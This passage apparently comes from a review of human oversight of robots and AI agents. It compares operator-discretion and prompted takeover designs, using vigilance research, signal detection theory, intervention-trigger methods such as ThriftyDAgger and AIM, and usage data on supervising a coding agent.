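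Without prompts, the operator also has to find out which robot needs attention. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) notes that an operator's workload rises and awareness of the situation falls as the number of robots grows. It cites Fleet-DAgger, which directs the operator to the robots with the highest risk or uncertainty but assumes identical robots and does not account for network delays.

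An experiment with simulated rescue robots measured the effect of prompting operators. *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) first reported it, and *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues) describes it in more detail. Thirty people each supervised six robots that were searching an office building for victims. Each person completed three 15-minute sessions, one with no alarms, one that showed all the robots with faults, and one that showed faults one at a time in order of arrival.

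Showing all the faults reduced the total time that faulty robots waited for the operator's attention from 1,210 to 933 seconds. The total wait for robots with a victim in view also fell, from 1,559 to 1,303 seconds, although no alarm drew attention to victims. This suggests that the alarms freed attention for the main task. But the participants did not find more victims, cover more ground or report a lower workload.

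Showing one fault at a time did not clearly reduce either delay. In a second experiment, with eight robots, the system showed faults one at a time, starting with the quickest to repair, which is the best order for a simple queue. People found no more victims than when they could see every fault and choose for themselves. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people switch tasks less efficiently when they can't choose when to switch. If so, a system that prompts operators should show them which machines need help but let them decide the order.

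### The cost of an intervention

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that human-gated methods place a heavy burden on supervisors, who must watch continuously, and cannot work when a few people supervise many robots. They define the burden of interventions as

B = C(L + I).

C is the expected number of times control passes to the person during one attempt at a task. L is the delay from switching, counting both the takeover and the handback, and I is the expected number of actions per intervention. The unit is the time one action takes.

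Suppose L is 20. Four interventions of 5 actions each take 4 × (20 + 5) = 100 units, whereas one intervention of 40 actions takes 20 + 40 = 60, even though the person performs twice as many actions. If switching is instant, L is 0 and the four short interventions take less, at 20 units compared with 40. The two options are equal when L is about 6.7.

The delay can be long because a person has to stop other work, get control of the robot and understand what is happening. At the aquarium, even the fastest change from one booth to the other took nine seconds, and Sakai's team thought this might be because it was hard to catch up on the conversation. A good prompted design therefore avoids repeatedly calling the operator for just a few seconds.

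The same group's earlier *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reduces such short calls by using different thresholds for takeover and handback. A previous method, SafeDAgger, used one threshold for both, so control could pass back and forth while the robot was near it. LazyDAgger hands back control only once the robot's proposed actions are much closer to the person's, as a thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21. On three simulated tasks, it reduced switches of control by an average of 60%. The supervisor in those tests was a trained program, so they don't show how much easier the work would feel to a person.

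The burden formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is the main burden a discretionary design puts on the operator. Watching for rare events is mentally demanding and stressful. The omission can even make discretion look less burdensome than prompting, because an operator who is already watching can take over quickly.

Suppose the robot needs four interventions of 5 actions each in a mission of 1,000 time steps. If the operator is already watching, L might be only 2, and the formula gives a burden of 28. If the operator is doing something else until the prompt comes, L might be 20, and the burden is 100. But the first operator also spends the other 972 steps watching, so their total is 1,000 steps, 900 more than with prompting.

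That saving depends on accurate prompts. If each false alarm takes 20 steps of switching and leads to no useful action, 45 false alarms would cancel the entire 900-step saving. That is a false-alarm rate of 4.5% over the 996 steps that need no takeover. The calculation also assumes that a discretionary operator watches all the time. An operator who only glances at the robot now and then spends less time on it but will notice fewer problems. Hoque and colleagues tested their own trigger with ten people who supervised three simulated robots while doing another task.

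### How newer systems use prompts

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) argues that human intervention in software agents' work should be "event-driven rather than continuous", because constant involvement would cancel the efficiency gains of automation. Cheng and Cheng suggest involving a person when an action has a large financial or operational impact, when the model's confidence falls below a threshold or when a case is unfamiliar. Company rules or the law may require human involvement in other cases.

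They also want a separate component to manage these requests for all of an organisation's agents. It would find the right person, send them the context and return their answer to the agent. Its records could help to adjust the triggers. If people keep approving the same kind of action, the organisation might stop asking about it, and if they often overrule the agent, it might add constraints. Many of these requests are for approval rather than takeover, but the argument about scarce attention applies to both. That argument is about design, though, and the paper has no measurements of how well such triggers catch mistakes.

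*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to robots that stack rings, pack pencil boxes and handle mahjong tiles. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, monitors each robot through its cameras. If something has gone wrong, such as a ring getting stuck on its peg, the system first tries a recovery it has learned, then checks new images to see whether the robot can continue. It requests human help if it has no suitable recovery, if the recovery fails, or if the robot has stalled without disturbing the scene.

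Liu's team say one operator can supervise several robot stations because the system needs help only at these points. In a 14-minute session with four stations, the robots completed 22 of 31 attempts without a takeover or a separate recovery. Human control took up 11% of the stations' combined time, which for a single operator would be about six minutes of work, or 44% of the session. If each station independently needed help 11% of the time, two or more would need it at once only about 6% of the time.

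Robots can also need less help as they learn from takeovers. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight attempts in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. Takeovers could also have fallen because the monitor missed more failures, but the robot's unaided successes rose from one in eight to six in seven over the same rounds. This is a small sample from a single task. In *Recova*, a model does most of the monitoring, so the operator's free time depends on how reliably that model detects failures.

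### Adding discretion to prompts

In the station trial, the system did not prompt the operator in 13 of the 85 cases that needed a takeover, and the trial's rules kept the operator from looking for them. A design that combined prompts with discretion would have let the operator act in such cases while keeping the other advantages of discretion.

Suppose a trigger misses 15% of the moments that need a takeover, and an operator working without prompts misses 40%. If their misses are independent, a design that uses both misses 0.15 × 0.40, or 6%. In practice they may often miss the same moments. For example, when a robot keeps driving down a tunnel it has already explored, a motion sensor might not detect a problem and a busy operator might not notice one.

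*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working combined design in which a floor operator and a teleoperator supervise twelve robots. The floor operator walks among the robots, resets their equipment and can call for a takeover of any of them from a portable keyboard. A predictive model can also call for one. The teleoperator receives a notification of either call and takes control through a virtual-reality headset. Teleoperation skills can take weeks or months to learn, which makes the teleoperator the more expensive worker, and the arrangement spares them from watching the robots and walking between them.

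The floor operator's decisions also train the model. When the floor operator calls for a takeover, the system labels what the robot observed at that moment as an example of needing help. It takes examples of not needing help from normal operation. The operator's own calls therefore provide the data for better prompts, though the model will also miss the kinds of problems the operator misses. The trained robots succeeded in 80 to 95% of attempts across four tasks, but those figures don't separate the model's contribution from the floor operator's.

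The main objection to combined designs is that people who expect prompts may stop watching, a problem researchers call complacency. The 6% figure assumes that operators stay as alert as they would be without prompts. If prompts relax operators so much that they miss 90% of the cases the trigger misses, the combined design misses 13.5%, which is still slightly better than the trigger alone and much better than the unprompted operator. But if the trigger misses half of all needs, the combined design with the same relaxed operator misses 45%, compared with 40% for an alert operator without prompts. A combined design can therefore be worse than pure discretion if its trigger is poor and people trust it anyway.

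The two intended benefits of a combined design also conflict, because an operator who uses the time between prompts for other work can't also watch for missed failures. Zhai and colleagues avoid this by giving the two jobs to different people, which means paying someone to watch. The floor operator has a reason to stay alert because their job is to call for takeovers rather than wait for prompts, but they too might come to rely on the model if it usually requests a takeover first.

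## Whether operators step in without a prompt

Leaving takeover to operators' discretion works only if they take over at the right moments. They may not notice the trouble, or they may notice it but hold back because they doubt their own judgement or don't want to interrupt. They may also act too late to help, or when the machine needs no help. These failures need different remedies. For example, a clearer display helps operators who can't see a fault, but does little for those who have seen it and worry about looking foolish.

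These failures are hard to tell apart by observation. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, imagines a driver who looks up from a film as the car nears unfamiliar roadworks and replies "I'm ready". The driver may have understood the scene, or may only have looked up because the car asked. Feng separates looking at the road, understanding it, intending to intervene and being able to control the car. These develop at different rates, and an eye-tracking camera measures only the first.

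### Watching for rare events

Research on how well people keep watch unaided began during the Second World War. British radar operators on patrol aircraft missed more German submarines the longer they had been on watch, even though they were extensively trained and clearly motivated, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on how tank crews and similar teams monitor their surroundings. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

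Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test that Mackworth designed. A pointer moved round a plain white surface like a clock hand, one step every second, and participants had to report when it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 steps. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

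Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The break restored it completely. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

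In one variation on the test, participants also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and detection rose sharply. In another, a second display showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and participants knew in advance to expect more signals then. This had no effect on detection. Klein and Feltmate conclude that a noticeable interruption helps but urging people to be attentive does not. The call therefore probably worked by breaking the monotony, and telling operators to stay alert is a weak safeguard.

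Many machine failures last longer than the momentary skips in Mackworth's clock test. Signals become easier to detect as they get longer, up to about four seconds, so an operator is more likely to notice a robot that stays stuck than Mackworth's participants were to notice a skip. The clock task is more like monitoring a software agent that clicks the wrong option and moves on to the next page.

### Seeing something and not reporting it

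Someone who fails to report a signal may still have seen something. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can distinguish signals from ordinary events, called sensitivity, from how much evidence they require before reporting one, called the criterion. In the standard version,

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion. H is the share of real signals that the person reports, F is the share of ordinary events that they wrongly report as signals, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve.

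Suppose an operator reports 84% of real faults and wrongly reports a fault in 2.3% of ordinary moments. Sensitivity is then 3 and the criterion is 0.5. If the operator becomes more cautious about reporting and the criterion rises to 1.5, they report only 50% of real faults and give false reports in 0.1% of ordinary moments. Their sensitivity is still 3, so they can distinguish faults from normal running as well as before.

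Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether detection declines because people become less sensitive to signals or because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. A third possibility is that people briefly stop attending to the display. The causes are easy to confuse because people make so few false reports in these tasks. A stricter criterion would normally reduce false reports, but when they are already close to zero, it looks like a loss of sensitivity.

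Thomson and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2016 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe. Participants had to respond to words for four-legged animals, and one group also saw words for other animals, which led to more false reports. When the researchers compared only the targets with these lures, the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Other researchers disputed how far the result extends, and Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every task. But later evidence points the same way. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that one study found all three causes, but that later studies using its method found only the stricter criterion and lapses to be robust.

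Some of what looks like inattention may be reluctance to report a doubtful signal. One explanation is that people start out expecting too many signals, then reduce their reports to match the true rate. A 1978 analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation. An operator who learns that a machine rarely fails would likewise demand stronger evidence before acting. That is reasonable on average, but as a machine improves, its operator may let a larger share of the remaining failures pass.

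### Reliable automation and a second job

Mackworth's participants mostly had one thing to watch, but operators often have other work, as in the Spot sessions without alerts, where they also had to check pictures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this situation with 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

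Each person completed four 30-minute sessions. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

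Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency, but it could also be a sensible division of attention, since steering needs constant input and a predictable display seems to need less checking. Either way, the operator looks at the display less often and misses more failures. The result also makes it hard to defend operator discretion by citing how well people perform when they only monitor, since they may perform much worse with a second task.

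### Taking over too late

Even an operator who notices a failure may take a long time to deal with it. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and attribute it partly to lost skills and partly to lost situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. An operator who has only been watching, not making decisions, may have to reconstruct the situation after the failure.

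Endsley and Kiris tested this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, helped people make decisions. They then made the system fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept beforehand affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris attributed this loss mainly to a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

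This suggests giving operators a regular part in the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation, in which a person and a computer share a task. Sharing keeps the operator involved, but it also leaves them with some of the work that the automation was meant to save.

On the road, the operator has little time to piece together what has happened. In one simulator experiment, people supervised a partly automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards that could make the automation fail. They got worse at detecting hazards as the drive went on, and they also did worse when hazards could appear in less predictable places or when there were more events to check. Participants reported high workload and stress even though the car drove itself.

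A car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 30 metres every second. If a failure brings no warning and the driver needs two seconds to notice it and two more to understand it, the car travels about 120 metres before the driver chooses what to do. Driving researchers usually measure takeover time from the prompt, which leaves out the time a driver would need to notice the failure unaided. A short takeover time after a prompt is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the same driver would respond without one.

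### Holding back and stepping in needlessly

An operator who suspects trouble has to weigh the harm of waiting against the cost of a needless takeover. If p is the chance that the trouble is real, H the harm that a takeover would prevent and C the cost of an unnecessary one, it is worth stepping in when

p > C / (C + H).

If failing to step in when needed is nine times as bad as stepping in needlessly, the operator should act once the chance of trouble passes 10%. If embarrassment or annoyance makes stepping in needlessly seem three times as bad as it is, they will wait until the chance passes 25%. An operator who also underestimates the chance of trouble, because they assume the machine knows better, will wait longer still.

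The social consequences of a takeover are likely to matter most when it interrupts another person, as in a conversation. In a pilot in Kyoto, nearly half the operators who could take over a dialogue never did. It is unclear from that number alone whether they were reluctant to step in or believed no help was needed.

A chess experiment provides more direct evidence on self-doubt. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) recruited eight players from a local club for a game in which two partners share each move. The "brain" names a type of piece, and the "hand" decides how to move it. On every turn, the human player chose a role and the AI took the other. The AI, a chess engine called Maia that was trained to predict human moves, played at the level of an intermediate club player. The participants didn't know how strong it was.

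Some players took the engine's unexpected moves as signs of superior insight. An operator who explains away odd behaviour like this might let a real failure continue. Yet the players' ratings ran from 400 to 2200 and the engine's was fixed at 1500, so the strongest players had little reason to defer to it. Others found the odd moves frustrating, and average trust in the engine was only 2.87 out of 6. Doubt about one's own judgement is therefore a cause of inaction, but a sample of eight is too small to show how common it is.

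The study also recorded when players changed roles, which they did in 133 of the 381 choices analysed. Positions got worse by an average of 0.43 pawns on turns with a switch and 0.33 pawns on turns without one, as measured by a strong chess engine. Players switched more often in fragile positions, where a mistake matters more. Those positions could explain the worse moves, so the difference may not mean that people change control at bad moments.

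Nargund and colleagues think that players underused their freedom to switch, because deciding who should do what takes effort on top of playing chess. The evidence for this is weak, since players switched on 35% of turns and nobody knows what the best rate would have been. The game also required a choice on every turn, so players never had to remember that they could step in, unlike an operator who supervises a machine that keeps running.

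Before the game, players said which role they would prefer with partners of different strengths, but only three of the eight then behaved accordingly. The researchers also trained a model to predict switches from gaze, facial expression and the state of the game. It was right 64.7% of the time, while about 64.5% of the choices in its dataset were not switches. The comparison is rough because the model made a prediction for each second of a turn, but it suggests that the decision to take control is hard to predict from behaviour.

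### How people supervise a coding agent

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The share of sessions they ran without any approvals also roughly doubled, to over 40% by 750 sessions. These trends are consistent because someone who approves each action can stop a mistake before it happens and has less need to interrupt. The product's default settings, which require approval for every action, may explain part of the change.

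Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring. There are other possible reasons for it. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors:

| Why users interrupt Claude Code | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
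| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

If experienced users have the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns. The study did not count the errors that users let pass, so that 3% could be every turn that needed such an interruption or a small fraction of them. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so users rarely have to watch for as long as Mackworth's participants did. The longest turns are more like his test, and by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes.

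The agent also stops to ask for clarification, and it does so more often than users interrupt it. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study on its blog, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted in 7.1%. The most common reason the agent stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 11% of stops were for approval. Few of these are prompts for a takeover in the strict sense, and Anthropic warns that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Still, although users of Claude Code can interrupt whenever they like, on difficult work they also rely heavily on the agent to ask.

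Human involvement seems to be lowest on the most complex tasks, where errors are probably hardest to spot. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes wrongly labelled them as having human involvement.

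Supervision without prompts may also look more effective in coding than it would in other fields. A programmer can run tests and review the finished code before releasing it, so an error that nobody noticed at the time may do no harm. Anthropic cautions that supervision could develop differently in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### Training, experience and a lighter load

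Supporters of discretion can reply that better preparation would fix these problems, and some kinds of training do help. People who practise with frequent signals do better later, even when signals are rare, and feedback on performance can reduce or remove the decline. In one experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, several hundred practice trials made detection automatic, and performance then stayed steady throughout the watch.

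A designer could apply this by adding simulated faults to an operator's training and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. But this practice works best when the fault looks much the same each time, so it would prepare someone better for a stalled robot than for an agent that misreads a request in a new way. General training and motivation are not enough, as the radar operators showed.

With experience, operators learn to recognize trouble, which may be why experienced Claude Code users interrupt more, but they also learn that trouble is rare. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because there was less to correct, but the improvement would also give them less practice at noticing errors and more reason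 to expect none.

Reducing the operator's workload has stronger support, since people in the flight simulation did well when monitoring was their only task. Those sessions lasted just 30 minutes, though, and Mackworth's participants had suffered most of their decline by about that point. Breaks are the best-supported remedy for longer watches. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest requires two operators for each machine.

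### One machine or several

An operator of several machines must also decide where to look. When signals can appear in different places, people detect fewer of them and tend to watch the places where signals are most likely. An operator of several robots might therefore watch the one that often gets stuck and miss a fault in one that has always worked.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether extra displays make attention fade faster. When people watched three displays at once, the decline began with the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. More displays may keep people busy enough to prevent boredom, but beyond a fairly low level of demand, extra work made performance worse again.

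There would be a delay even if operators paid perfect attention. An operator who spends five seconds on each of twelve robots in turn returns to each one once a minute, so it would take them about 30 seconds on average to see a fault that appears at random. Helping one robot delays their checks on the other eleven. The alarms that shortened delays with six simulated rescue robots reduced this kind of searching.

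The evidence therefore suggests that one person can supervise one machine without prompts under fairly narrow conditions. The operator must have no competing task and watch only for short periods, and failures must be visible and last long enough for a late response to help. A programmer following a short coding task or an expert correcting a robot in a laboratory session can meet these conditions, but a driver on a long motorway journey usually can't. If an operator has several machines or a second job, relying on discretion alone means that some failures will go unnoticed and others will have to wait for attention.

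## How a system detects that it needs a person

Prompts can make up for an operator's lapses only if the trigger fires at the right moments. This is hard because a trigger usually relies on the same sensors, and often the same training data, as the policy that is failing. Every trigger measures a proxy for the need for a person, such as how long the machine has stood still or how unfamiliar its surroundings are, and it fails when the proxy is a poor guide to that need.

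### Fixed rules

The simplest trigger compares a measurement with a limit the designer chose in advance. The station robot's rules on silence and repeated directions work this way, as does the Spot robot's rule about standing still. Jiang and colleagues gave Spot a second rule, which issued a prompt when the explored area had not grown for 10 seconds. This rule detects a robot that keeps driving through a tunnel it has already mapped.

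Fixed rules are easy to explain, and operators can often see what set one off. Their main weakness is that someone has to anticipate each failure. They also tend to respond late, since a robot must stand still for a while before its stillness suggests trouble. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested a rule that counted the time since a simulated robot arm's hand had last moved by more than a centimetre. The rule responded to 88% of failed attempts, but on average only at step 133 of 220. It also responded to 7% of successful attempts.

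### Disagreement among trained policies

Another possible trigger is the "doubt" that Kelly and colleagues measured, which is the disagreement among several networks trained for the same task. The networks produce different outputs where training data are sparse, so wide disagreement suggests an unfamiliar situation.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, combined doubt with a second measure. Their system leaves the policy in control only if

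‖ā_r − a_h‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where ā_r is the networks' average action, a_h is the expert's action and σ² is the variance of the networks' proposals. The limits τ and χ are fixed. Only the condition on doubt can serve as a trigger for a person who is busy elsewhere, because the other condition requires the expert's action at that moment. In these experiments the expert was a program that could supply an action at every step.

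Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum that the policy had to balance. They set the limits so that each condition, used alone, let the policy act in the same share of states. The doubt condition let it act in states close to the training data. The condition on the difference between actions also let it act in scattered, often dangerous states where its output matched the expert's by chance. On a simulated running robot, the doubt condition produced better policies for the same loss of performance during training.

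This approach assumes that familiar states are safe. Menda and colleagues describe an exception, the "bottleneck", where even an expert must pass close to danger to finish the task. Threading a ring over a peg is one example. Every demonstration includes this step, so the networks may output nearly the same action, even though a small error there ruins the attempt.

### A worked example of a confident failure

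Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a block and carry it to a box on its right. Five networks each propose a sideways speed for the arm in centimetres per second, where positive numbers mean towards the box. The system prompts the operator if the variance of the five proposals exceeds 4.

On one attempt, an unfamiliar object is on the table, and the networks output 10, 14, 7, 16 and 13. Their average is 12 and their variance is 10, so the system issues a prompt.

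On the next attempt the gripper closes just beside the block and holds nothing. In every demonstration the gripper closed on the block and the arm then moved to the box, so all five networks have learned to move right once the gripper has closed. They propose 12.1, 11.9, 12.0, 12.2 and 11.8. The variance is 0.02, far below the limit, so the system does not prompt the operator and the arm moves to the box empty. An operator would have moved the arm back towards the block, at perhaps −5. The policy's action is therefore badly wrong when the variance is lowest. A rule that detects when the arm stands still would not trigger a prompt either, because the arm is moving normally.

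Real policies fail in this way. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in general-purpose robot policies, shows two of them missing a grasp and then continuing with the placing movement.

Results in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) suggest roughly how many steady failures a related trigger misses. The trigger monitors a single policy that plans several actions ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again. Successive plans overlap in time, and large differences between them suggest erratic behaviour. The trigger adds up these differences over an attempt and responds when the total passes a level that 95% of successful attempts stay below. In simulated tasks where the policy mostly failed by making no progress, the trigger caught 44% of failures.

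Agia's remedy was a second monitor, a vision-language model that used video of the attempt to assess whether the robot was making progress. Together, the two monitors caught 93% of these failures, with a 7% increase in false alarms. In these 2024 experiments, GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond. It also needed the video, because with only a single image of a box-closing task, it classified every successful attempt as a failure. *Recova* (2026) relies on a similar monitor to decide when its robots need help.

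### Predicted difference from the person's action

The missed grasp suggests that a system could instead prompt the operator when it predicts that their action would differ greatly from its policy's. The policy's proposed velocity differed from the operator's by 17 centimetres per second, so a system that could predict this difference would issue a prompt even if its networks agreed closely.

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built such a predictor, in a method called SafeDAgger. While a reference driver's actions are available, the system labels each camera image as unsafe if

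‖π(o) − π*(o)‖² > τ,

where π(o) is the policy's action for the image o and π*(o) is the reference driver's. It then trains a second network to predict the label from the image. From then on, the second network can call for a takeover without first finding out what the driver would do. Zhang and Cho argue that its job is easier than driving, since it may only have to tell a crowded road from an empty one.

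It can still miss a confident failure if its training included few similar cases. It also misses errors in anything the designers left out of the comparison. Zhang and Cho compared only steering angles, in a racing simulator, so a policy that steered correctly but failed to brake would have counted as safe.

A more basic objection is that the system's action can differ from the person's without being a mistake. Two drivers can pass an obstacle on opposite sides and both be right. A two-centimetre difference hardly matters while a gripper crosses open space, but it can ruin a grasp. Menda and colleagues concluded that any single limit on the difference will be too strict far from danger or too lax near it.

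SafeDAgger also used its predictor to end takeovers, so one wrong prediction could return control to the policy almost at once. Hoque and colleagues changed this in LazyDAgger. Once the person is in control, their actions are available to the system, so LazyDAgger compares them directly with what the policy would have done instead of predicting the difference. It also adds random noise to the person's actions so that the policy is trained on more of the states around the trouble. This noise isn't a problem for a simulated supervisor, but it might make a human driver over-correct, as Kelly and colleagues feared with DAgger.

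### Novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger, the 2021 method by Hoque and colleagues, addresses the problem of bottlenecks by measuring two things. Novelty is the variance among several networks, each trained on a different random sample of the demonstrations. Risk estimates how likely the policy is to fail from the current state:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γ^(t′−t) · 1_G(s_t′)]

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q̂(s, a)

Here 1_G equals 1 when the task has reached its goal and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all later time steps t′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant success count for less. Q̂ is a network's estimate of Q. Training on recorded steps fits this estimate to 1 at the goal and to γ times the value at the next step elsewhere.

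This measure rises with both the chance of failure and the number of steps needed to succeed. If γ is 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 10 steps has a risk of 0.10, while one that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a risk of 0.63. The designer must also supply a test that recognises success, which is easy when the task is to put a ring on a peg and much harder when it is to hold a conversation.

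The system has separate rules for takeover and handback:

- It prompts the person if Novelty(s) > δ_h **or** Risk(s, a_r) > β_h.
- It takes control back if ‖a_r − a_h‖² < δ_r **and** Risk(s, a_r) < β_r.

Either warning is enough to start a takeover, but both measures must be within their handback limits before it ends. Hoque's team set the limits from data. The user chooses a budget α, the share of time steps at which the system should ask for help. The takeover limits, δ_h and β_h, are then set so that a share α of the states the robot has visited exceeds each one. For handback, β_r is the median risk of those states, which makes it much stricter than β_h, and δ_r is the average difference between the robot's and the person's actions in states where the person was in control.

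With a budget of 1% and 10,000 recorded states, 100 states exceed the limit for risk and 100 exceed the limit for novelty. The system can therefore prompt at up to 2% of states if none exceeds both limits. The main experiment came close to this, with novelty causing takeovers at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. A budget also fixes how often the system prompts, regardless of how serious the situation is. A system with an excellent policy will still prompt in the worst 1% of its states, almost as often as one with a poor policy.

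In that experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Every method started from the same 30 demonstrations. The interactive methods then had 10,000 more steps, during which a person could take over using a keyboard. The table gives the results, with human actions averaged over successful training attempts.

| Method | Human actions per training attempt | Successes without help | Successes with help available |
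|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | none | 24 of 100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Hoque and colleagues conclude that the trigger's requests are as informative as takeovers timed by a human expert. The table doesn't quite show this, because ThriftyDAgger also collected more than twice as many human actions per attempt as human-gated training did. Its strict handback rule kept the person in control for longer, so the policy had more corrections to learn from. The better result may be due as much to the length of the takeovers as to their timing.

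A second experiment points the same way. A surgical robot learned from camera images to route a cable around four pegs, and this time the two methods used similar numbers of human actions, 15.2 and 13.9 per attempt. ThriftyDAgger's policy then succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts and the human-gated policy in 10, but this difference is too small to be strong evidence.

The trigger does save the supervisor time. A supervisor who watches the ring task throughout spends about 117 steps on each successful attempt. With ThriftyDAgger, they spend 43.6 steps in control, plus the time needed to switch, so they save time unless switching takes more than about 80 steps per takeover.

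### Learning to imitate a person's decision to step in

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* describes the adaptive intervention mechanism (AIM), which was designed to address the shortcomings of uncertainty as a trigger for human intervention. In one simulated drive, the car ahead suddenly turns right and the human expert wants to intervene, but the disagreement among the networks, which serves as the measure of uncertainty, stays too low to trigger a request for help. Later in training, the policy can handle a certain curve, but the disagreement there is still high enough to trigger a request.

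AIM instead trains a network Q to score each action by how likely a person would be to step in. Its loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

J = E[(Q(s, a_h) + 1)²] + E[f(a_r, a_h) · (Q(s, a_r) − 1)²],

where f equals 1 if ‖a_r − a_h‖² > ε and 0 otherwise. The first term pushes the score of the person's own action towards −1. The second pushes the score of the robot's action towards +1, but only if the two actions differ by more than ε. Suppose a person brakes where the robot would have accelerated. Braking then gets a score near −1 and accelerating a score near +1. If the robot later learns to brake in that situation, its action gets the low score and the reason for a prompt disappears.

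Another term makes each step's score consistent with the scores that follow it. A state that leads to trouble therefore also gets a higher score, so the system can prompt the operator before the robot makes a mistake. Removing this term cut the success rate on a driving task from 0.82 to 0.57.

The system prompts the person when the score of the robot's action exceeds a threshold β, set so that 5% of the robot's recorded states score above it. Like ThriftyDAgger's limits, β changes with the data, so lower scores alone don't mean fewer prompts. Handback follows the rule described earlier, with ε set to the average squared difference between the robot's actions and the person's.

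The driving task took place in MetaDrive, a simulator with heavy traffic and obstacles. The success rate is the share of test drives in which the policy reached its destination alone.

| Method | Expert actions used | Total steps driven | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 |
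| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 |

Each method was allowed 2,000 steps that involved the expert. For human-gated DAgger, every step counted because a person had to watch them all. For AIM, after a short warm-up, only steps with the expert in control counted. AIM therefore received about twice as many corrections as human-gated DAgger and almost four times as much driving experience. This is a fair way to account for a person's attention, and it shows how much more a system can learn from the same hours of supervision, but it doesn't show that AIM chooses better moments for correction than a watchful person. New policies trained only on the corrections AIM had requested performed about as well as policies trained on corrections from another human-gated method.

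The comparison with the other prompted methods is fairer because all of them used about 2,000 expert actions. AIM's lead there is good evidence that its trigger works well. But ThriftyDAgger did no better than human-gated training, even though it had a budget advantage.

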